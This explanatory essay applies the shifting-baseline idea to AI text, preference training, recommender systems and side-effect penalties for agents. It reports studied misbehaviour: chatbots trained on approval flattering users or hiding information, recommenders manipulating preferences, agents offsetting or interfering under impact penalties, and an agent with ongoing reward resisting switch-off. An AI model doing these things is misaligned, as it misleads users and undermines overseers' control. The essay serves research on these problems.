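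Average similarity can also hide a loss of variety. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that AI-written news articles were less similar to human ones on average, but their similarity scores varied less.

*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a conceptual paper, distinguishes changes in a community's language from changes in a model. Model collapse requires retraining, but a community's norms can shift without it if people repeatedly choose, reuse and keep phrases that chatbots offer them. For example, if teachers adopt a chatbot's wording for feedback and their school later writes it into its marking criteria, students who phrase things differently may lose marks, even though no model has been retrained.

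The paper also describes how people judge phrasing partly by what they are used to, so wording that becomes common starts to seem right. This is the nearest equivalent to shifting baseline syndrome in the literature on AI-written text, because people's sense of what is normal changes along with the wording they are judging.

The change may be too small to notice in any single year. If a profession replaced 3% of its remaining original phrasing each year with wording from a fixed set of machine-generated phrases, nearly half of its phrasing would come from that set after 20 years.

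Language changes even without machine influence, so comparing today's writing with that of 2021 would attribute too much of the change to machines. Liapis and Panagopoulos propose a counterfactual baseline, the language a community would have had if nobody had adopted machine wording. It resembles dynamic B0 in fisheries and is just as hard to estimate. Researchers have approximated it for single words by projecting earlier trends forward, and one such study found that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with a language model.

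There is less evidence of effects beyond vocabulary. Experiments have found that writing with a chatbot can change people's arguments and opinions, but usually within single sessions. According to Liapis and Panagopoulos, there is no evidence yet that AI text has changed the concepts a community uses. People can also stop using a chatbot's typical words once they recognise them. The word "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts after publicity about ChatGPT's frequent use of it, possibly because authors had started to edit it out.

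## Assistants and recommenders trained on what users want now

Suppose the people around a bay decide how heavily to fish it, and each generation accepts a 10% fall from the stock it first saw. The first generation finds 100 units of fish and leaves 90. The second takes 90 as normal and leaves 81. After ten generations the stock is 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35. If an AI system managed the fishery and its developers scored it on each generation's approval, they would record ten successes.

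Every cohort in this example judges its own period accurately, as Pauly's fisheries scientists did, but the result depends on how far back the cohorts look. If no cohort let the stock fall more than 10% below the level the previous cohort first saw, the stock would drop only in every second cohort and end at 59. If they all applied the 10% limit to the original 100, the stock would never go below 90.

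An approval score is a moving baseline, like the five-year mean in the fish alarms, but it shifts with people's idea of an acceptable fish stock. More accurate fish counts won't correct it unless they change what people want. Developers train chatbots and recommenders on this kind of approval, measured by ratings and clicks, so it matters whether approval remains a good guide after people get used to having less.

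### Wanting less

Philosophers have discussed this problem as adaptive preference formation. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) describes it as an unconscious change in what people prefer in response to the options open to them. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. He objected that such preferences are not autonomous, because they come from circumstances and not from the person's choice. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried more about the effects. People who live with poverty or an unequal marriage may lower their expectations until they say they are content, and others can then treat their contentment as a reason to change nothing. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that this is a problem for any account of well-being based on happiness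 or satisfied desires.

The usual objection to discounting people's stated wants is that it is paternalistic. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, raises this objection against Sen, who doubts that people's choices always show what is best for them. One reply is to count only the desires people would have if they were well informed. But *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* points out that the stricter this condition is, the more it encourages policies that override what people actually want. Sen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein look to democratic deliberation instead.

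Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that the goal should be capability, meaning what people are able to do, and that they should decide for themselves whether to do it. A government can ensure everyone has enough to eat without forbidding fasting. By the same reasoning, people living beside a river can choose whether to fish for salmon only if the river has some. Someone still has to decide which capabilities matter, and if they do so by asking people what they want, adaptation can distort the answers again.

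Adapting can also be sensible. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), Hugh Breakey defends giving up a desire because it has little chance of making you happy, which he calls Hellenistic adaptation after the Stoics and Epicureans. A hopeless desire brings disappointment, anxiety, the discomfort of wanting, and conflict with other desires. Nussbaum accepts that adults are better off for no longer wishing they could fly. Breakey distinguishes such adaptation from the fox's mistake, which is a false belief about the grapes, and from resignation, in which people still have the desire but conclude that their happiness doesn't count.

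Someone with a lowered baseline fits none of these descriptions well. The fox has seen the grapes, and Breakey's adapters are aware at some level that their efforts are failing. A young fisher who has never heard of large grouper never wanted to catch them, so he has no such desire to give up. His preferences are adaptive only in the broad sense that his circumstances shaped them.

The difference affects the remedy. Breakey discusses the philosopher Donald Bruckner's test, under which an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. The young fisher's preference would probably pass, because he cannot learn by reflection how big the catches used to be. He needs that information first, and it may or may not change his mind.

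### Gains and losses from a reference point

People tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is called reference dependence, and they usually give losses more weight than gains of the same size. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. When they described the options as saving 200 people for certain or taking a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When they described the same options as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance of no deaths, only 22% did. The second wording moved the reference point from everyone dying to nobody dying.

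A shifted baseline could change people's decisions. Suppose a marsh has 20 pairs of lapwings, down from 100. A plan would raise the number to 40, but farmers would lose grazing that people value as much as 15 pairs. Suppose two people agree on these effects, care equally about lapwings, and count losses double. The one whose baseline is 20 pairs sees a gain of 20 and a loss of 15, which comes to 20 − 30 = −10, and rejects the plan. The one whose baseline is 100 pairs sees the 20 extra pairs as reducing a loss, so they count double. That comes to 40 − 30 = +10, and this person supports the plan.

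People may keep their reference point even when they know about something better. Researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who had reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those with the unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Some may have had good reasons, such as a tight budget, but the result suggests that people may not want more just because they hear that more is possible.

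The philosophers Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test to detect irrational attachment to the present state. They were mainly interested in whether improving human intelligence would be good, but the test applies to any quantity that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that both raising and lowering the quantity would be bad overall needs to explain why its present value is the best one nearby, since few values can be. A resident who opposes both 40 pairs of lapwings and 10 would have to explain what is special about the current 20.

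There can be good reasons to keep things as they are. Changing them may do more harm than good, as it might for people who have built houses on the drained marsh, or it may risk something much worse. To allow for such reasons, Bostrom and Ord added a double reversal test. Suppose a disease threatens to halve the lapwings, and managers permanently flood a field to keep the number at 20. Years later the disease disappears and the population starts to climb towards 40. If the residents would not drain the field to bring it back down to 20, they have a strong reason to think that flooding the field would have been good even without the disease.

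The reversal test would not have stopped the ten cohorts. Each would have welcomed more fish at no cost and accepted fewer in return for a larger catch, so none was attached to the present state for its own sake. The test compares the present with steps up and down from it, and can leave out the original 100. It also gives the past no special status. Someone who wants exactly the lapwing population of 1900 could be asked why a larger one would be worse.

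### How a baseline gets into preference training

Preference training relies on a reward model, the second model that learns to predict which of two answers raters will pick. It gives every answer a score r, and developers set the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts the raters' choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When developers adjust the main model to raise its scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before.

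Suppose a user asks for a sensible target for a river's salmon. Answer A recommends keeping the present 20,000 fish, and answer B recommends restoring 60,000. If 70% of raters prefer A, the gap between the two answers' reward scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With a standard penalty of strength β for departing from the original model, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). If β is 0.25, the odds rise thirtyfold, so a model that used to give each answer half the time will now give A about 97% of the time, well above the 70% of raters who preferred it. A stronger penalty would reduce the effect.

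The raters' baselines affect their choices. Raters who know only depleted rivers may find 60,000 fish excessive, while a fisheries historian may find 20,000 very few. If the company uses the same ratings for years, the model's norm becomes outdated, and if it replaces them, the norm shifts. In a long decline, the older ratings might be closer to what the river once supported.

Raters can also choose only between the answers they are shown. If both answers describe a population of 20,000 salmon as healthy, raters can't reward an answer that mentions the 100,000 that used to be there. The reward model may then score such an answer poorly or unpredictably, because it was trained on no examples like it.

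### Whose preferences count, and when

Most training methods assume that people's preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined what happens without that assumption. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that chooses actions step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function that scores each step. They added a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a can change θ as well as the state s:

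T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), with reward R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here T gives the probability of each new state and new θ. The same event can get a different reward depending on which version of the person judges it.

In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob does not want to see them, so he rates the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further one +100. The total reaches zero at the second step and becomes positive at the third, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, and plans at least three steps ahead, does best by converting him. Bob before and after the conversion would disagree about which behaviour is best, and the mathematics doesn't determine which of them is right.

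Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose:

| Objective | Whose preferences judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out help in improving on them |
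| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's at that step, with no planning ahead | Can still favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the person | Often permits only inaction |

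ParetoUD permits only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having the system do nothing. Among these, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

A recommender trained on long-term engagement comes closest to the real-time objective. The usual preference training of chatbots resembles the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this could explain why chatbots flatter users or hide information.

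All eight objectives either risk influence that people would not want or are too cautious to be useful. Even the initial objective, which seems safe, can go wrong. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that serves this first ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. Limiting how far ahead the system plans isn't a general solution either, since clickbait gets the highest reward over a single step.

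These are toy examples, and the paper assumes that the system knows all of a person's possible preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the conflict would remain even with perfect information.

They also suggest that the model could describe a society whose collective preferences change. The system that served the ten cohorts followed a version of the real-time objective. The initial objective would have had it serve every later generation according to what the first one wanted. The natural-shifts objective would hardly have helped, because people's baselines move without any AI. In the Twitter study they moved within a few years, and a system that let preferences develop as usual would leave the forgetting in place. Telling people how many fish the bay once held would even count as influence under the paper's definition if it changed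 what they later wanted.

### Recommenders that shift preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used simulated users to test whether a recommender can avoid changing people's preferences. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle. At every step the recommender offered a selection of items, and the user tended to choose one close to that direction. The users' preferences were adaptive by design, shifting after each choice towards whatever the coming items seemed likely to satisfy, though current preferences slowed the change.

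The researchers made users more predictable, and so easier to engage, in some parts of the circle than in others. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove most users to the same place, and one that accounted for only the next choice did so more weakly.

They then asked how much people would have valued the items they chose if their preferences had developed differently. One comparison used each person's initial preferences. The other used "natural" preferences, which meant those the person would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. (Designers of penalties for side effects face a similar choice of baseline.) The researchers also trained a recommender to do well on both comparisons as well as on engagement. Its results appear in the last row:

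| Recommender aims for | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement and both comparisons | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender was the best of the three when judged by users' current preferences, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences users started with. The third recommender stayed much closer to both references but lost about 30% of the engagement, which the paper describes as a slight loss. Its high scores in the last two columns are unsurprising because the researchers trained it to achieve them.

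In a more demanding test, Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders using only what a real company could observe. They trained a model of user behaviour on past choices, then used it to train the new recommenders. They scored each recommender by adding up the three values, using the simulated users' true preferences. The recommender trained with the comparisons scored 15.52, and the one trained without them scored 3.36. The model of user behaviour had overestimated the worse recommender's score at 7.17, but it ranked the two correctly. The simulated users were much simpler than people, and the researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded.

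Neither comparison uses a baseline from before the user joined. If someone joins a video service already believing that an empty sea is normal, a recommender that preserves their initial preferences will preserve that belief too.

### Models that echo their users

Chatbots mostly train on ratings pooled from many users, so they could entrench the opinions of a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this with a group of people and one AI, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps taking noisy measurements. The AI combines people's beliefs and reports the result, and people treat the report as independent evidence although it contains their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become more confident, then count it again when the AI reports their updated beliefs back to them.

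Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ how much weight people give the AI's. With N − 1 people, each round trip multiplies the echoed confidence by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

When the number of people multiplied by both weights is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while evidence from new measurements accumulates only steadily, so the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4. With both weights at 0.05, it is 0.25, so the echo dies away and the group finds the right number. A large group doesn't necessarily cross the threshold, because people tend to trust a summary of millions of opinions less than a friend's opinion.

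When trust is below the threshold, the group settles on the truth only because everyone keeps taking unbiased measurements. People can't do that for a question about the past, such as how many salmon a river had in 1900. If they judge by the river they see today, their estimates will centre on the present number, and the group will settle on that number even when trust is low.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano played both 100 people discussing four contested topics and the authority they consulted. After 200 rounds, the participants had converged on nearly the same view, close to one extreme or the other. The simulation involved no retraining. Since one model played every part, some of the convergence may have come from its biases.

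Their evidence from real users is more mixed. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in a year of people's messages to ChatGPT models on one site. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. In a separate analysis of the most active users, variety fell on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage because something else could have changed at the same times.

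Less variety is also different from a lower baseline, because a population could converge on an ambitious target for salmon as easily as on a modest one. Entrenchment would, however, make a low baseline harder to change once it was common.

### What people want after seeing the records

The cohorts' approval may be a poor guide to what they would have chosen with better information. People can accept a 10% fall without preferring it, and those who learn what the bay once held may want much of it back. The British bird survey offers some support for this, since older participants knew the past better and were more likely to see a need for conservation work. But the older participants may have differed from younger ones in other ways, and the Californian electricity customers mostly kept what they had even when they could see the alternative.

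Developers could test this during preference training by giving one group of raters the two answers about salmon and another group the same answers with a dated count from 1970. Suppose 70% of the first group prefer to keep 20,000 fish, but only 40% of the second group do. The score gap would change from +0.85 to −0.41, and the same training procedure would favour restoration. If the two groups made similar choices, ignorance of the past would not explain the modest target.

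An assistant could give users the same information, and Llama 2's results suggest that a model may already contain older facts that it leaves out unless asked. Training on user satisfaction could discourage it from offering them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her. Similarly, a user may give a higher rating to an answer that calls the local river healthy than to one that lists what the river has lost.

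Informing people also requires choices that can steer them. An assistant could truthfully describe a river with 20,000 salmon as "up from 15,000 in 2010" or "down from 100,000 in 1970", and each sets a different reference point. It could give both comparisons, but it would still be choosing the years.

Learning about some losses may only make people unhappy. Nobody can bring back the great auk, and Breakey's argument suggests that people are better off not spending their lives wanting it. But if a fish stock could recover, people who wrongly think it can't will see little reason to protect it. An assistant that describes a loss should therefore also say whether it can be reversed, if that is known.

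### Obeying, informing or representing others

Applied to the bay, the main designs would work out as follows:

| Design | Stock after ten cohorts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Obey each cohort | 35 | The decline continues with everyone's approval |
| Show each cohort the records, then obey | 35 if they ignore the records, 90 if they all hold to the original level | Takes time, and the presentation can steer people |
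| Give weight to past and future people | Depends on the weights | Can overrule the people alive now |

Following users' current preferences respects their authority over their own lives and doesn't require a developer to decide what they ought to want. For a choice of film or recipe, there seems to be little reason for an assistant to do anything else. Decisions about the bay are different because each cohort's choice also constrains later cohorts.

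Informing people first leaves the decision to them, which answers much of the charge of paternalism. But a cohort may understand the records perfectly and still take the extra fish, because it gets the benefit while later cohorts bear much of the harm. Suppose the extra catch is worth 15 to the present cohort, and the smaller stock causes a loss of 10 to that cohort and to each later one. The present cohort gains 5 overall, so it takes the extra fish. Counting the losses of nine later cohorts at about 6% of their full value would be enough to reverse the decision.

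Somebody would have to set that weight, and the developers of an assistant have no obvious right to do so. Past people's preferences also wouldn't reliably favor conservation, since many of them drained marshes and killed wolves on purpose. Future people can't be consulted, and predicting their preferences would bring back the shifting baseline. A tenth cohort that grew up with 39 units of fish might be quite content, so a system that aimed to satisfy its predicted preferences would treat the decline as acceptable. Representing future people would have to mean protecting what they are able to choose, as Nussbaum proposes for people alive now.

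An elected body could set the weights in advance and apply them only to losses that later cohorts could not reverse, which would limit how often living people were overruled. People would still disagree about which losses are irreversible, as they did when assessors lowered the target for jackass morwong.

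## Penalties for side effects and the state they compare with

A rule against irreversible losses needs a baseline, the state from which losses are measured. AI safety researchers had to choose one when they tried to stop artificial agents, programs that learn to take actions that earn a reward, from doing needless damage. They had to write the baseline into a formula, so they compared and tested several.

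Harmful side effects arise because a reward usually covers only the task. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room gains nothing by walking around a vase, and no designer can list everything it should leave alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues for discouraging unplanned changes in general, on the grounds that the environment is "already pretty good" by people's standards and a random change is therefore more likely to be very bad than very good. That premise is doubtful when the environment is already degraded, as in a lake that has lost most of its fish.

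### Reward minus a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as:

total reward = r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the present state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance between them, and the weight β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. With a suitable weight, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the reward a robot would gain by walking through it to save time, while the penalty for breaking eggs is smaller than the reward for making an omelette.

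The researchers considered three baselines. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that each one rests on a different assumption about how the world came to suit people:

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The world was already well arranged |
| Never acted | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start | The world would arrange itself well without the agent |
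| Last step | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at its last step only | The world keeps adjusting to what the agent does |

The never-acted baseline goes back to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), which compares the world with one in which nobody ever turned the AI on. Turner and colleagues introduced the last-step baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it in a revised version of their paper.

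The formula also needs a distance. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0)

R(s, y) is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to get from s to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. R is 0 if the agent can't get from s to y. When γ is 1, R is 1 if y is reachable and 0 otherwise. A robot that breaks a vase receives a penalty because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, and the penalty is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

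### A lake that loses one unit a day

Suppose a lake holds 100 units of fish that do not breed, and an agent removes one unit a day for 50 days. The lake has 101 possible states, from 0 to 100 units. After the first day the agent can never get back to 100, so with γ at 1 it has lost one state in 101. Every further unit costs the same, which means that the distance is proportional to the number of missing units. The table counts it in units and sets β at 1. The last two columns show what happens if the designers ignore distances of up to 2 units a day, so that trivial changes don't paralyse the agent:

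| Day | Stock | Last-step penalty | Never-acted penalty | Last-step, 2 units ignored | Never-acted, 2 units ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 48 |
| Total for 50 days | | 50 | 1,275 | 0 | 1,176 |

The last-step baseline already reflects the fish the agent removed on earlier days, so the distance stays at 1 however empty the lake becomes, much like the gap from a five-year mean. That distance is within the tolerance, so the agent can remove half the fish without a penalty. The never-acted baseline stays at 100, so the penalty starts on day 3. The starting-state baseline gives the same figures here because this lake doesn't change by itself.

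The published penalties have no such tolerance, but the two baselines still lead to different behavior. Suppose each unit of fish earns a reward of 10 and the agent plans for exactly 50 days. Under the last-step baseline, each unit it removes brings a penalty of only 1, so it fishes every day. Under the never-acted baseline, a unit removed on day t is penalized by 1 on that day and every later day, for a total of 51 − t. That total is less than 10 only in the last nine days, so the agent fishes only then, and the lake ends with 91 units.

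The never-acted baseline protects the lake only if nobody resets the baseline. If operators restart the agent every 10 days and measure changes from the stock at that moment, the total penalty falls from 1,275 to 275. If they restart it every two days and ignore differences of up to 2 units, the penalty falls to zero. The last-step baseline is equivalent to restarting the agent every day. A developer who replaces an agent with a new version would have to carry over the old baseline deliberately.

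### Why researchers chose the last-step baseline anyway

The last-step baseline became popular through tests in which the other two baselines led agents to cause damage. A penalty based on the starting state counts every change against the agent, including the movement of a clock's hands, so the agent has a reason to stop changes it didn't cause.

Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, a gridworld in which the agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, who will eat it. Once the sushi is eaten, no state that contains it can be reached, so an agent with the starting-state baseline can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

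The never-acted baseline avoids this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. It fails differently in a second gridworld, where a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent loses points for as long as the vase survives. The agent therefore does best by taking the vase off, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. Under the last-step baseline, the agent is penalized only once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by breaking it later.

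In a third gridworld, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it will stay stuck. The researchers trained agents by trial and error for 10,000 episodes on every combination of baseline and distance, using the weight that worked best for each. These are the results for relative reachability with a discount factor below 1:

| Test | Desired behaviour | Starting state | Never acted | Last step |
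|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Leave the customer's food alone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Rescue the vase and leave it safe | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Push the box somewhere it can still move | Passes | Passes | Passes |

On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the bad one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. The failing agents scored 0, so the penalties had caused the behaviour they were meant to prevent. In the box test, an agent without a penalty also scored 0, and relative reachability fixed this with all three baselines. A cruder distance, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, failed with all three, because moving the box in either direction makes that return impossible and so both moves receive the maximum penalty.

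Turner and colleagues got similar results with a different distance measure, attainable utility. It penalises any increase or decrease in the agent's ability to pursue other, randomly generated goals. With the last-step baseline, an agent that planned nine steps ahead passed all five of their gridworld tests. With the never-acted baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt, and with the starting-state baseline, it blocked a pallet on its way to a person.

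These experiments are good evidence that a poorly chosen baseline can create bad incentives, but weaker evidence that the last-step baseline is safe. The researchers designed each world to expose a particular fault, and most of the worlds did not test for slow damage. Turner's episodes lasted at most 20 steps.

One version of the never-acted baseline, which used relative reachability with γ at 1, also passed all three of Krakovna's tests. It penalises only irreversible losses. The agent can always put a rescued vase back on the belt, so rescuing it incurs no penalty for the agent to offset. In the lake, every removal is irreversible, so this version would still give the full penalty of 1,275. Its weakness is that it does not penalise reversible damage, even if repairing it would take years.

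### The door and the car

The last-step baseline also has trouble with delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized. Both teams dealt with this by simulating what would follow the agent's action and comparing it with what would follow if the agent had done nothing at that step.

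Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that the last-step baseline is not always enough. In their example, an agent has to go to a shop. It must open the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The last-step penalty penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the agent's penalty. If the agent had never acted, the vase would be whole, so an agent with that baseline does better to close the door. The team had earlier adopted the last-step baseline, but in this paper they recommended the never-acted one.

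Their new method rewards the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, such as putting flowers in the vase, but leaves out tasks that would have become impossible anyway. In the sushi test, an agent without this filter interfered with the food in every episode, and an agent with it never did. When a neural network only estimated the future rewards, the filter reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. To prevent offsetting, they suggested giving the reward in every state where the task is done, so that an agent would lose reward if it broke the rescued vase.

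*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes three problems with that solution. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore other damage. Many tasks have no clear point at which they are done. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. The paper concludes that offsetting was unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline that would allow the agent to close the door but not to break the vase.

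Their review also questions whether doing nothing is a sensible standard, since for a car on a motorway it means a crash. Victoria Krakovna's team had noticed the same problem with the last-step baseline. If the car would crash whenever its driving agent stopped acting, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee inside it, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that "doing nothing" is usually well defined in toy environments but much less so in the real world.

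### Later work

Most of this work dates from before 2022, and the penalties have not been used much beyond simple environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the attainable utility penalty on four tasks in SafeLife, a set of larger, randomly generated worlds based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The penalty needed only one randomly generated goal for the agent to finish its task and avoid many side effects. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that such measures are hard to apply to advanced agents, because they require knowledge of the environment's full state.

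Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) generalises the attainable-utility penalty so that weaker overseers can score each action of a stronger agent against a cautious default action at that step. *HarvestBench* (2026) has no penalty and instead tests whether language-model agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals when their instructions don't mention the harm. It could show whether agents avoid damage without a penalty, but only damage they do themselves.

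### When others empty the lake

Both counterfactual baselines, never-acted and last-step, leave out harm that others cause. This is intentional. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna lists as a requirement that the penalty cover only the agent's own effects, not events in the environment, including what other agents do. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) accept that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but say these "don't count as side effects" because the agent doesn't cause them.

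Suppose other boats take one unit of fish a day from the lake while the agent does an unrelated job on the shore. After 50 days, half the fish are gone. Under either counterfactual baseline, the agent's penalty is zero every day. Under the starting-state baseline, its daily penalties add up to 1,275 over the 50 days, and it could reduce that total by sinking the boats.

This baseline treats sinking boats to save fish and taking sushi from a customer as the same kind of act. People might want the fishing stopped and the meal left alone, but neither the distance nor the baseline reflects that preference. Krakovna told AXRP that a useful impact measure probably can't be neutral about what people value, and suggested giving some reachable states more weight than others. Someone would then have to decide how much weight a full lake deserves, and a person who has only known the lake half empty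 might choose a low weight.

A penalty measured against the never-acted baseline also fades when the agent joins in the fishing. If the boats take one unit a day and the agent takes another, the lake is empty on day 50, when it would otherwise have held 50 units, so the penalty is 50. But the baseline keeps falling, because the boats alone would have emptied the lake by day 100. The penalty therefore shrinks by 1 a day and reaches zero on day 100, although the lake is still empty.

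Small shares can add up too. If 50 agents fish the lake and each has a tolerance of 2 units, each can take 2 without penalty, even under the never-acted baseline, and together they take all 100. A penalty on the combined catch would prevent this, but somebody would have to apply it to all the agents at once.

A lake that was already depleted when the agent arrived raises the opposite problem, because the agent may have a reason not to repair it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing its job. The agent should capture it, but an impact penalty would discourage this because the penalty approach assumes that the world already suits people. Attainable utility would also penalize an agent for restocking a lake from 20 units to 100 if the extra fish changed what it could achieve. Relative reachability with γ at 1 would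 not penalize restocking, since more fish put no state out of reach, but it would not reward it either.

Designers could keep two baselines, as weather services do. The agent's reward could depend on a comparison with what would have happened if it had never acted, while the system separately reports how far the number of fish in the lake has fallen since a dated count. That figure would not affect the reward, so the agent would have no incentive to sink the boats, but people could see that half the fish had gone and decide whether to act. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement.
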